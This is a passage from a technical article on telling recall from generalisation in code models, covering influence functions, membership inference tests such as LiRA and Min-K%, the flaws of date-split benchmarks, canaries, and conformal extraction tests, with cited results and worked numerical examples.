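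However, tracing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the predictions get worse as more data is removed. The language models in these tests were also only fine-tuned, whereas a code model learns most of its code in pretraining, the long first stage of training on the whole corpus.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to small models that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed and gave no finite score for 45% of the text blocks. With a correction that kept the numbers finite, the predictions scored only 0.17 to 0.22 against retraining. MAGIC worked much better over short stretches, scoring 0.86 to 0.99 over 100 steps on the larger model, which had 152 million parameters. A short stretch can show a file's influence only if the model trained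 on the file during those steps.

The rankings also varied between training runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters), the new ranking of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. A file that is influential in one run may therefore have little influence in another run on the same data.

Influence methods can also be tested by checking whether the texts they rank highly are related to the output. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus minus the sentences that supported certain facts. They kept only the facts that the first model knew and the second did not, then looked for the removed sentences in the influence rankings. At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of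 the fact, such as Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top ten mentioned only one part. Such sentences may well have helped the model, but a developer who assumed that the top-ranked text was the source would usually be wrong.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise notes that several studies found only weak agreement between influence estimates and the effects of removing or reweighting data in large language models. But removing data has a larger effect when the estimates are better. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest for a set of facts, then retrained the model. Its accuracy on those facts fell by 8% when TRAK used the standard loss to rank the documents, and by 40% when it used their alternative.

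### Does spread-out influence mean generalisation?

Influence rankings could help distinguish recall from generalisation. If a model recalls a file, most of the influence on its output should come from that file or a few like it, whereas if it generalises, many files should each contribute a little.

Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of training sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence on the outputs they studied with a 22-billion-parameter model. But individual sequences had little effect. One of their prompts was the start of a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list, with its variables renamed to single letters. A highly ranked sequence for an 810-million-parameter model merely repeated the letters A, B and C, while one of the top sequences for the 52-billion-parameter model was a binary search in another language, Java. The Java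 sequence's score of 0.015 means that an extra copy would make the output only about 1.5% more probable.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested the idea on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones on arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. They then used EK-FAC to rank five million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

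The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents ranked below the top 500, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

For mathematical questions, the influential documents more often showed how to do the calculation. The 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope for all 20 slope questions with the larger model, and for 16 of 20 with the smaller. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line through two points. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, which would be surprising if the model were recalling a separate answer each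 time. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not show this pattern.

Among the most influential documents for mathematical questions, pages from the question-and-answer network StackExchange were ten times as common as in the pretraining data, and other code was twice as common. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less probable, so these figures do not show that it helped overall. Lee and colleagues found that worked arithmetic examples and, more weakly, arithmetic written as code were also overrepresented both among documents that made answers more probable and among those that made them less probable. Removing the worked examples stopped their model from learning the task, while removing the code had about the same effect as removing random data.

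The results on how widely influence was spread support the theory less clearly. After adjusting for how much information each answer contained, individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, which fits the idea that the model drew on many sources. But for the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a greater share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, so influence was more concentrated where the model seemed to be generalising. Ruis and colleagues say that this may be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated question was unrelated to that question. They also suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence on factual answers over many documents.

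If that is right, spread-out influence can be a sign of recall. Similarly, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* that near copies of a text share the influence on it while making it easier to extract. Concentrated influence does not prove recall, because new code for a library that only one training file uses may depend heavily on that file without repeating a line of it.

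The contents of the top-ranked files and their influence on other outputs are more informative than just the spread of influence across files. A tester could ask a code model for several date formatters with different names and formats. If the same files influence all of them, the model has probably learned a procedure. If one file strongly influences only the formatter that matches it, recall is more likely.

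Even this evidence would depend on the accuracy of the influence estimates. Ruis and colleagues checked theirs by removing influential documents from fine-tuning data and retraining, which lowered accuracy more than removing random documents did, but they could not do the same for pretraining. They also acknowledge that their sample of 2.5 billion tokens may have missed rare documents with much greater influence on the mathematical answers, although they consider this unlikely.

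### Text matching and frequency counts

When the training data are public, searching them for the output is much simpler. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds long word-for-word matches between a model's response and its training data and shows the documents that contain them.

Such a search would probably find the file containing the thirty-line function with the odd constants, and more reliably than an influence function would. In Yu and colleagues' tests, BM25, a standard keyword search, did well throughout because the invented function names appeared in both the questions and the documents, and real source code is also full of distinctive names.

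But a match shows only that the text was in the training data, and the search would find the textbook prime test just as easily. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes similar wording from causal influence. The lack of a match doesn't rule out recall either, since the training copy may differ slightly from the output.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, count patterns across the whole corpus instead of looking for a source. Their measure, distributional memorisation, is the correlation between the probabilities a model gives to its outputs and how often related phrases occur together in the training data. For translation, for example, they count how often a phrase and its translation appear together. In the Pythia models, the correlation was strongest for factual questions. In translation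 and reasoning, larger models produced more novel outputs and relied less on frequent patterns.

The measure needs no retraining and no gradients, but a correlation with frequency can have more than one cause. In a corpus of code, `i++` is common at the end of a loop header because it is usually the right thing to write there. A model would therefore give it a high probability whether it applied the rules of the language or had only learned how often programmers write `i++` there.

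## Membership inference: testing whether a file was in the training data

Searching the training data works only if they are public, and the developers of most commercial models keep theirs private. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data, and it needs access only to the model. Training on a file usually lowers the model's loss on it, so an unexpectedly low loss suggests that the file was in the data. However, it is hard to know what loss to expect from a model that has not trained on the file.

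Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the test for classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They called it an attack because an outsider could use it to learn, for example, that a patient's record was in a hospital dataset. They trained several models to imitate the one under test and observed how these models responded to records inside and outside their own training data. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of response.

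In 2018, Samuel Yeom and colleagues proposed a much simpler test, which flags a text as a member if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (2025) notes that such a threshold could match the accuracy of more complex attacks. But using one threshold for every file doesn't account for how predictable each file is. Any competent model has a low loss on the textbook prime test, so Yeom's test would flag it whether or not the textbook was in the training data. Yeom's test could also easily miss the thirty-line function with the odd constants, because the loss on that function may stay fairly high even after the model has trained on it.

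### The likelihood-ratio attack

Nicholas Carlini and five co-authors published the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, in 2022. It compares the model's loss on a file with what other models achieve on the same file. The tester takes four steps:

1. Train many models like the target, some with the file (IN) and some without it (OUT), as for counterfactual memorisation.
2. Measure each model's loss on the file, and fit one normal distribution to the IN losses and another to the OUT losses.
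3. Measure the target model's loss on the file, ℓ.
4. Divide the probability density of ℓ under the IN distribution by its density under the OUT distribution.

With μ for the mean of each distribution and σ for its standard deviation, the ratio is

Λ = p(ℓ | μ_IN, σ_IN) / p(ℓ | μ_OUT, σ_OUT)

Suppose the losses on the odd function average 1.00 for IN models and 1.20 for OUT models, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 1.00, the ratio is about 7.4, so this loss is about 7.4 times as likely if the model trained on the file as if it didn't. For the prime test, suppose the averages are 0.30 and 0.31 and the target model's loss is 0.30. The ratio is then about 1.0, which is no evidence either way, even though the loss is far lower than for the odd function.

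Counterfactual memorisation is the gap between the IN and OUT averages, while LiRA estimates which group a given model belongs to. If the gap is small compared with the variation between training runs, the likelihood ratio will be close to 1 for both members and non-members. LiRA can therefore detect only members whose inclusion in the training data had a measurable effect on the model.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, many also report how many members a test detects at a low false-positive rate, which matters more to someone making an accusation.

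*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied LiRA to GPT-2-style models with 10 million to one billion parameters, using comparison models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Since LiRA is one of the strongest known tests, tests that need less compute are unlikely to do much better on models of this kind.

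### Scores that need no comparison models

Most membership inference tests of large models use only the target model's token probabilities. The main scores differ in how they adjust for how hard the text is to predict.

| Score | What the tester calculates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The average of −log P over all tokens | Members should have a lower loss |
| Compression-normalised loss (zlib) | The loss divided by the size of the compressed text in bytes | Keeps repetitive text from looking like a member |
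| Min-K% | The average of −log P over the K% least probable tokens | Ignores tokens that any model would predict |
| Min-K%++ | The average standardised log-probability of the K% lowest-scoring tokens | Allows for the model's uncertainty at each position |
| Neighbour | The loss minus the average loss on slightly altered copies | Compares the text with others of similar difficulty |
| ReCaLL | The change in loss when the tester puts known non-members in front of the text | Unrelated text should disturb the prediction of members more |

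Suppose a ten-token line of the odd function has nine routine tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, and one token for an arbitrary constant. The constant has a probability of 0.5 if the model trained on the file and 0.001 if it did not. The average loss is 0.12 with training and 0.74 without. Min-K% with K = 10 uses only the constant, so its scores are 0.69 and 6.9 respectively, which are much further apart.

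Min-K%++ replaces the log-probability of each token with

zᵢ = (log P(yᵢ | earlier tokens) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of every token that could come next, weighted by each token's probability. Suppose the model gives the true token a probability of 0.3. If a single other token gets the remaining 0.7, that token is more probable than the true one, and z is −1.5. If the 0.7 is spread evenly over 700 tokens, the true token is by far the most probable, and z is +1.5. A high z where many tokens could follow is better evidence of membership than the same probability elsewhere.

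*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar correction. It subtracts a multiple λ of the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from each token's loss. With λ = 1, this is the numerator of the Min-K%++ formula with its sign reversed. The method also counts only the first occurrence of each token in the text, because repeated tokens are easier to predict. It refines an existing approach rather than using a new kind of evidence, and the paper reports gains of up to 3.5% in average AUC.

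These corrections cannot separate recall from generalisation, because the model's loss and uncertainty are close to zero both for a perfectly memorised constant and for the `i++` in a loop header. A model that had not trained on the file would predict only the `i++`.

Subtracting a single reference model's loss from the target model's loss takes less compute than LiRA. The reference model should have trained on similar data but not on the file. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found this hard to arrange in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They tried eight reference models, most of which did poorly, and averaging all eight did not help. Developers tend to collect everything they can from the web, so their datasets overlap. If the reference model also trained on the file, subtracting its loss removes part of the signal the tester is looking for.

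### Why pretraining leaves so little trace

Duan and colleagues applied five of these tests to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. From each domain, they took 1,000 members from the training portion of the Pile, the text collection Pythia trained on, and 1,000 non-members from its test portion. They cut each text to at most 200 words. For the largest model on the Pile as a whole, the loss had an AUC of 0.513, and the best test, which used a reference model, reached 0.558. No test exceeded 0.6 in any domain except GitHub code, where the best reached 0.69 for the same model.

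The encouraging result for code is probably misleading. On average, 76.9% of the seven-word sequences in GitHub non-members also appeared in the training data, compared with 32.5% for Wikipedia. The researchers had excluded any non-member that shared more than 80% of its 13-word sequences with the training data. They suspect that this removed so much ordinary code that the remaining non-members were mostly unusual files, which would be easy to recognise.

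Duan and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the way developers train language models, with about one pass through a very large dataset. In a separate set of models trained for one to 14 passes, the tests improved steadily with the number of passes. For the same reason, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Data Privacy*, tests work much better on fine-tuning data. A company's private repository may therefore be easier to detect in a model's fine-tuning data than in a huge pretraining corpus.

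In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use model capacity to explain the effect of data size. They separate what a model stores about its particular dataset from what it learns about the process that generated the data, which is close to the distinction between recall and generalisation. From hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, they estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. As the dataset grows, models memorise until they reach this limit, after which memorisation decreases and generalisation increases.

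Duan and colleagues also tested an OLMo model with one billion parameters, trained on three trillion tokens. If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for this model, its capacity is roughly 3.6 billion bits, or 0.0012 bits per training token. An equal share for a 500-token file would be 0.6 bits, less than the one bit needed to record a yes-or-no answer. Models do not share their capacity equally, since repeated or unusual files leave a stronger trace, but an average file would be nearly impossible to detect. On most of the data Duan and colleagues tried, the tests' accuracy was close to that of guessing.

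### Testing many files at once

A weak signal can become strong if the tester combines scores from enough files. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.6 for single files, and the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the scores are independent, averaging them over a repository of 100 files raises the AUC to about 0.99. Du and colleagues report that tests on whole documents and collections work better than tests on single passages.

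However, averaging also makes any systematic difference between the repository and the non-members used for comparison easier to detect. If the repository uses older libraries or simpler code, the average will become a very reliable measure of that difference rather than of membership. A positive result for the repository also doesn't show that any particular file was in the training data.

One way to make the comparison fair is to test a part of the system that takes little compute to retrain. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer's vocabulary is built by counting frequent strings in a sample of text, often taken from the model's own training data. The paper therefore builds tokenizers with and without a given dataset and checks which vocabularies are closer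 to the target's. For a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, the best test had an AUC of 0.771. A distinctive variable name in the vocabulary could help to show that a dataset was in the sample, but not that the model remembers any code from it.

### When members and non-members differ by date

To check a test, researchers need texts known to be members and texts known to be non-members. Few developers publish a random held-out sample, so researchers often take members from before a model's cutoff and non-members from after it. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. The newer articles mention new people and events, just as newer code calls new libraries. A test can therefore do well by recognising recent text without detecting membership.

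*Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examined six datasets that researchers had put together after the models were trained. A classifier based only on which words a text contains, with no queries to the model, showed that members and non-members differed strongly in all six. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that simple methods with no knowledge of the model reliably separated the two groups. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence that a test of the model detects membership, although these findings don't prove that such tests rely on the same clues.

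Duan and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the non-members. The table gives the AUC for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with three sets of non-members.

| Non-members | Wikipedia, loss | Wikipedia, reference model | GitHub, zlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Pile's test portion | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.690 |
| Only texts that share at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.908 |
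| Articles created from August 2023 onwards | 0.680 | 0.796 | Not tested |

The model and the members' source stayed the same, so the tests performed better because the non-members had become less like the training data. Thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the newer Wikipedia articles as members also wrongly flagged 7.5% to 10.3% of non-members from the Pile. A tester who relied on the newer articles would therefore underestimate the false alarm rate on the Pile's non-members.

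Researchers still use date-split benchmarks, often because they have no alternative for models with secret training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the problem with WikiMIA and adds a harder benchmark that compares old and new versions of the same articles. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) presents a test that needs only generated text, so it can be used on models such as GPT-5-Chat. But its new benchmark takes members from 2015 and 2016 and non-members from 2025. Ke and colleagues also report results on WikiMIA. The gains from these 2026 methods may be real, but date-split benchmarks cannot show how much of the improvement comes from detecting membership better.

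### Why a positive result is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, consider a data owner who wants to convince a third party, such as a court, that a model trained on their data. The owner has to show that the test would be unlikely to give a positive result if the model had not trained on the data. Measuring this false-positive rate would require training similar models on the same training set without the owner's data. The owner does not know what else was in that set and cannot afford to retrain a large model, so the rate remains unknown.

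Running a test on other files doesn't show how often it would wrongly flag the file in dispute, which may be much more predictable than most of them. Suppose a test flags only 1% of a thousand recent functions. That rate applies to a random function from the same source, but the test could still every time flag a textbook function that checks for primes, whether or not the model had trained on the textbook.

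Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag non-members that resemble a member. In their scenario, an auditor presents a positive result to a judge, and the defendant discredits it by running the same test on similar records that were not in the training data and showing that it flags many of those too. They conclude that tests can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but not which of them it trained on. For code, the group might be all the forks of one project.

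The obstacle is partly practical. With a small model and public training data, a researcher can train models without the disputed file (OUT models) and estimate the false-positive rate for that file, as LiRA does. For a commercial model, Zhang, Das and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that do not require retraining: canaries, watermarked training data and extraction.

A canary is a random string that an owner puts into their data before publication. The owner might generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random, and publish it in a comment in the source file. When a new model appears, the owner measures its loss on all 1,000 strings. If the model never trained on the published string, that string has a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The owner knows this false-positive rate without knowing anything about the rest of the training data, because they picked the string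 at random.

Watermarking can apply the same principle to many small choices. For example, the owner could write two equally natural versions of each of 100 comments, publish one version of each at random, and later check whether the model assigns the published version a higher probability more often than expected by chance.

Both methods require the owner to act before the developer collects the data, so they cannot help with code that is already public. A developer might also filter out random strings, and a string that appears only once may leave too little trace to detect. Shilov and colleagues' test barely detected sequences planted once but did well on those planted ten times. An owner could repeat the canary in every file of a repository, but a positive result would then show that the model trained on some of those files, not that it can recall the functions in them.

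Extraction can work with existing code. If a model outputs a long passage that it would almost certainly not have produced without training on it, the output is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, provided the tester can estimate how predictable the passage was.

### Tests on source code

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, compared nine tests on eight code models with 1.1 to 33 billion parameters. They built a benchmark called CodeSnitch from 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half came from two public collections of training code, and half from popular GitHub repositories and commits dating from 2024 or later, after the release of all eight models. Besides the general tests, they included two made for code, CodeMI and AdvPrompt-MIA, which train a classifier on features of the model's completions. These are the average results for Python:

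| Test | AUC | Members detected at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.612 | 10.6% |
| zlib | 0.589 | 9.5% |
| Min-K% (K = 30) | 0.608 | 10.3% |
| Min-K%++ (K = 30) | 0.595 | 11.5% |
| Reference model | 0.583 | 14.0% |
| Neighbour | 0.574 | 9.0% |
| ReCaLL | 0.796 | 28.1% |
| CodeMI | 0.511 | 0.0% |
| AdvPrompt-MIA | 0.565 | 9.0% |

Min-K% was no better than the plain loss. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the least probable tokens in a function are often variable names at their first appearance, which are hard to predict whether or not the function was in the training data. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* leaves out of its score any tokens that the programming language's grammar requires, such as the bracket that closes a list.

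ReCaLL seems to be the exception, but its advantage may come from the dates of the functions. It puts non-member functions in front of each text, and the researchers took these from the same period as the non-members in the test. The prefix functions shared runs of four or more tokens with the non-members and none with the members, so they may simply have helped the models predict other recent code. Functions from different repositories worked just as well, which rules out copying within a project as the explanation. But they also came from the same period, so the experiment could not rule out the effect of the date.

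A further experiment by Li and colleagues shows how strongly dates affect the other scores. They kept 600 members fixed and paired them with non-members from three periods. The AUC of the plain loss was 0.578 with the original non-members, 0.629 with code from late 2025, and 0.738 with code from the first seven months of 2026. The models' memorisation of the members had not changed, so the increase must have come from the newer code. The ranking of the tests also changed, with Min-K%++ doing better than ReCaLL on the 2026 code.

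Another result raises doubts about what the benchmark measures. The loss test had its highest AUCs, 0.650 and 0.653, on the two CodeLlama models, the ones for which Li and colleagues could not establish that the supposed members were in the training data. CodeLlama may well have trained on the same public code, but one would also expect this result if the test mainly separated older from newer code.

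The tests were sensitive to editing. Reformatting the member functions hardly changed the scores, but renaming variables lowered the AUC of the loss test for StarCoder2-7B from 0.608 to 0.548. Renaming variables and rewriting some statements lowered it to 0.466, which means the edited members tended to score as less likely to be training data than real non-members. Having another language model rewrite all the code in a conventional style before the test restored much of the lost accuracy, but it made ReCaLL less accurate on unedited code.

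*The Poisoned Chalice* (Koohestani, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested whole Java files instead of functions. It compared the plain loss with PAC, a score based on the gap between a model's most and least confident predictions, minus the average gap for copies of the file with some tokens swapped. On StarCoder2-3B, the AUC was 0.625 for the loss and 0.662 for PAC. On Mellum-4B, a model for completing code in an editor, the figures were 0.628 and 0.696. On SmolLM3-3B, a general language model, both AUCs were below 0.58.

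PAC detected near-duplicates of StarCoder2's training files about as well as it detected the files themselves, with AUCs of 0.661 and 0.662. This seems to conflict with CodeSnitch's results on edited code, but programmers' edits may look more natural than automatic rewrites. The similar scores also mean that a positive result cannot show whether the model was trained on the owner's file or on somebody else's modified copy.

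### How often a flag is right

The chance that a flagged file was a member depends on how common members are among the files tested, as well as on the test's false-positive rate and detection rate. Suppose a test detects 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and one file in ten is a member. Among 1,000 files, the test would flag five of the 100 members and nine of the 900 non-members. Five of the 14 flagged files, or about 36%, would be members.

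The same calculation for the tests on code shows how much a balanced benchmark can flatter them:

| Test | Members detected | False-positive rate | Flags that are right if half the files are members | Flags that are right if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 1% | 83% | 36% |
| Loss, in Li and colleagues | 10.6% | 5% | 68% | 19% |
| ReCaLL, in Li and colleagues | 28.1% | 5% | 85% | 38% |
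| PAC on StarCoder2, in Koohestani | 50.5% | About 26% | 66% | 18% |

Koohestani reports that 79% of PAC's flags in the StarCoder2 test were correct, but about two thirds of the test files were members or near-duplicates. The thesis's accuracy and precision figures imply a false-positive rate of 26%.

An owner can sometimes justify a starting estimate higher than one in ten. A model that trained on GitHub very probably trained on a project that has been public and popular for years, but the evidence for this comes more from the project's history than from the test. For a private repository that may have leaked, the starting estimate should be far lower, and the owner should have far less confidence in a flag.

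### Membership without recall

*Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) proposes membership tests for checking students' assignments. It treats a positive result as a sign that the model has "seen" or memorised the code, but having seen code is different from having memorised it. Even proof that *Think JavaScript* was in Codex's training data would not show that Codex needed the book to write the prime test.

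A membership test can also be positive for a file that the model cannot reproduce. In the LiRA example, a loss of 1.00 on the odd function was good evidence that the model had trained on it. But an average loss of 1.00 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.37 per token, so the model would almost never write the whole function correctly.

A negative result also doesn't show that a file was absent from the training data. A test that detects 5% of members misses the other 95%. If one file in ten is a member and the false-positive rate is 1%, a negative result from this test lowers the probability that a file is a member only from 10% to 9.6%.

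## Extraction measured against code the model has not seen

Unlike a membership test, extraction can show recall as well as membership. But a tester who prompts the model only with training data cannot tell how likely the model would have been to write the same passage without training on it.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with a deliberately absurd extraction method. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an instruction-following model, the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article and asked it to repeat them word for word. Because the model was only copying the prompt, it succeeded about as often on articles from after its cutoff (70.6% of 3,000) as on articles from its training data (70.1% of 3,000).

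Some published methods have a less obvious form of the same fault. One searches for a prompt that is shorter than a target text but makes the model produce it, and treats success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. It found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training cutoff. The second prompt contained several of Brunson's own words.

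In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), A. Feder Cooper makes a similar criticism of a study of books. The researchers prompted models with plot summaries and counted matches as short as five words, some of which the summaries may have supplied. Cooper argues that the researchers should have run the same fine-tuning, prompting and matching on books published after the model's training. Prompts for code can also supply matching words, since a function's name and description often contain words used in its body.

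Studies of code extraction usually use one of two designs, according to Meeus and colleagues. Some let the model write from an empty prompt and search the training data for its output. Others use the standard test, which prompts the model with a prefix from a training file and checks whether it produces the suffix. Neither design includes unseen code unless the researchers add it.

### The conformal test

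A control is a comparable text that the model is known not to have trained on. Researchers have mostly used controls as an informal check. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), for example, says that a sound procedure should find no sign of extraction in them. Cooper and colleagues instead use the controls to decide how high a score must be before it counts as evidence. Their conformal test, named after a statistical method based on ranks, has four steps:

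1. Choose a target false-positive rate α and fix the model, the prompts and the scoring method before looking at any scores.
2. Choose N controls in the same way as the candidates, which are the texts to be tested. Both should have the same source, format and length.
3. Score the controls and the candidates in exactly the same way.
4. Calculate a p-value for each candidate s, and claim memorisation if it is no greater than α.

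The p-value is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

Suppose a tester collects 999 functions written after a model's cutoff as controls, and will claim memorisation only if the p-value is at most 1%. The tester splits each function into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and scores it by the probability that the model generates the suffix from the prefix. The tester scores the candidate, the thirty-line function with the odd constants, the same way. If three controls score at least as high as the candidate, its p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.4%, and the tester can claim memorisation. If 40 do, the p-value is 4.1% and the tester makes no claim. At most nine controls may equal or beat the candidate, so it has to score strictly higher than the tenth-highest control.

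If the candidate were a non-member chosen in the same way as the controls, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top ten 1% of the time. This guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the scores. A false-positive rate below 0.1% would need more than 999 controls.

The 1% false-positive rate is an average over possible sets of control functions, and a particular set may contain unusually low or high scorers. With 999 independently drawn functions, the true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of sets. Functions from the same project are not independent because they share helpers and coding habits, so a tester would do better to take one function from each repository.

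The guarantee also applies to one candidate at a time. A tester who checks 2,000 functions that the model never trained on should expect about 20 false claims. A standard correction divides the permitted error among the candidates and can keep the chance of any false claim at 5%. With this correction, however, 999 controls are enough for only 50 candidates, and 2,000 candidates would need almost 40,000.

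### What the comparison leaves out

The conformal test compares many texts under one model, so it avoids the retraining that the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, needs to compare many models on one text. This is a great advantage with a large model. The conformal test also automatically adjusts for much of what makes code predictable. Closing brackets and loop headers, for example, raise the scores of candidates and controls alike, so they raise the threshold too.

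However, the guarantee holds only for a candidate drawn at random from the same kind of source as the controls. It fails for unusually predictable code such as the textbook prime test, as do the false-positive rates of membership inference tests.

The test's false-positive guarantee also fails when someone picks the candidate because of the model's output. Suppose a developer looks through 1,000 functions that the model never trained on and tests only the one with the highest generation probability. That function would beat the tenth-highest of 999 controls about 99.9% of the time, although the test's nominal false-positive rate is 1%. A developer who notices their own function in Copilot's output is in a similar position. To keep the guarantee, they would have to choose which functions to test without looking at what the model can reproduce.

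### Results on Wikipedia

The completion rates for OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, given earlier, come from Cooper and colleagues' trial of this test. They used 5,000 candidate passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 control passages from articles dated 2024. With greedy decoding, a passage scores 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The false-positive floor in the table is the lowest false-positive rate at which an exact match can pass the test.

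| Suffix length | Members completed exactly | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the members' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | About 5% |

About a quarter of the apparent extraction with 10-token suffixes is therefore what one would expect from predictable text alone, but one cannot tell from the comparison which matches those are. The floor for 50-token suffixes comes from a single match among the 5,000 controls, and that control contained text from before the cutoff, so the true floor is probably lower.

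Probabilistic extraction measures how likely the model is to generate the suffix, rather than recording a yes-or-no match. Cooper and colleagues calculated this probability for a model that samples only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. For a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold for a 10-token suffix was 0.95, because the model was also almost certain to generate many unseen suffixes of that length. The threshold for a 50-token suffix was only 0.0000089, or about 0.79 per token.

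Subtracting the false-positive rate reversed the ranking of the two suffix lengths, because short suffixes produce more matches but each match is weaker evidence of memorisation. After the subtraction, the researchers could claim memorisation for 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

Failing the test is also not evidence against memorisation. Every candidate was in the training data, yet about 97% of the 50-token suffixes failed. The model may have memorised some of them but given them too low a probability after this particular prefix. When the researchers sampled from the full vocabulary and relaxed the target to 10%, the share of members that passed exceeded the false-positive rate by 23 percentage points. Many passages that fail the strict test may therefore have left some trace in the model.

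*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* notes that work on memorisation usually tolerates false negatives, where a test misses memorised text, more readily than false positives. That makes sense for someone who wants to accuse a developer of copying, but the developer can't use a failed extraction test to show that a model has not memorised a file.

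### Single books and realistic numbers of queries

A copyright owner usually cares about one work rather than a rate across a population. To test a single book from the training data, Cooper and colleagues pair it with a later book by the same author. They divide both into overlapping windows, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and score every suffix. They round the highest score in the later book up to the next power of ten and use the result as the threshold for the earlier one. This threshold has no false-positive rate because there is no population to sample from.

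They tested four pairs with Llama 3.1 70B. Before setting the thresholds, they removed passages in the later books that quoted older texts, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens is about 0.38 per token, and no 50-token passage of new prose in the later books had a higher probability.

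Suffixes above the threshold covered more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and almost a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates (31.3%). For the thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one suffix was above the threshold. The thresholds are open to doubt, because a model's training data may include a famous book's characters through reviews and summaries but cannot include those of a new book. But the results do not depend on the exact threshold. With a threshold 100,000 times higher, the shares for the first three books were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

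Most of this text would never appear in practice. If a suffix has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is

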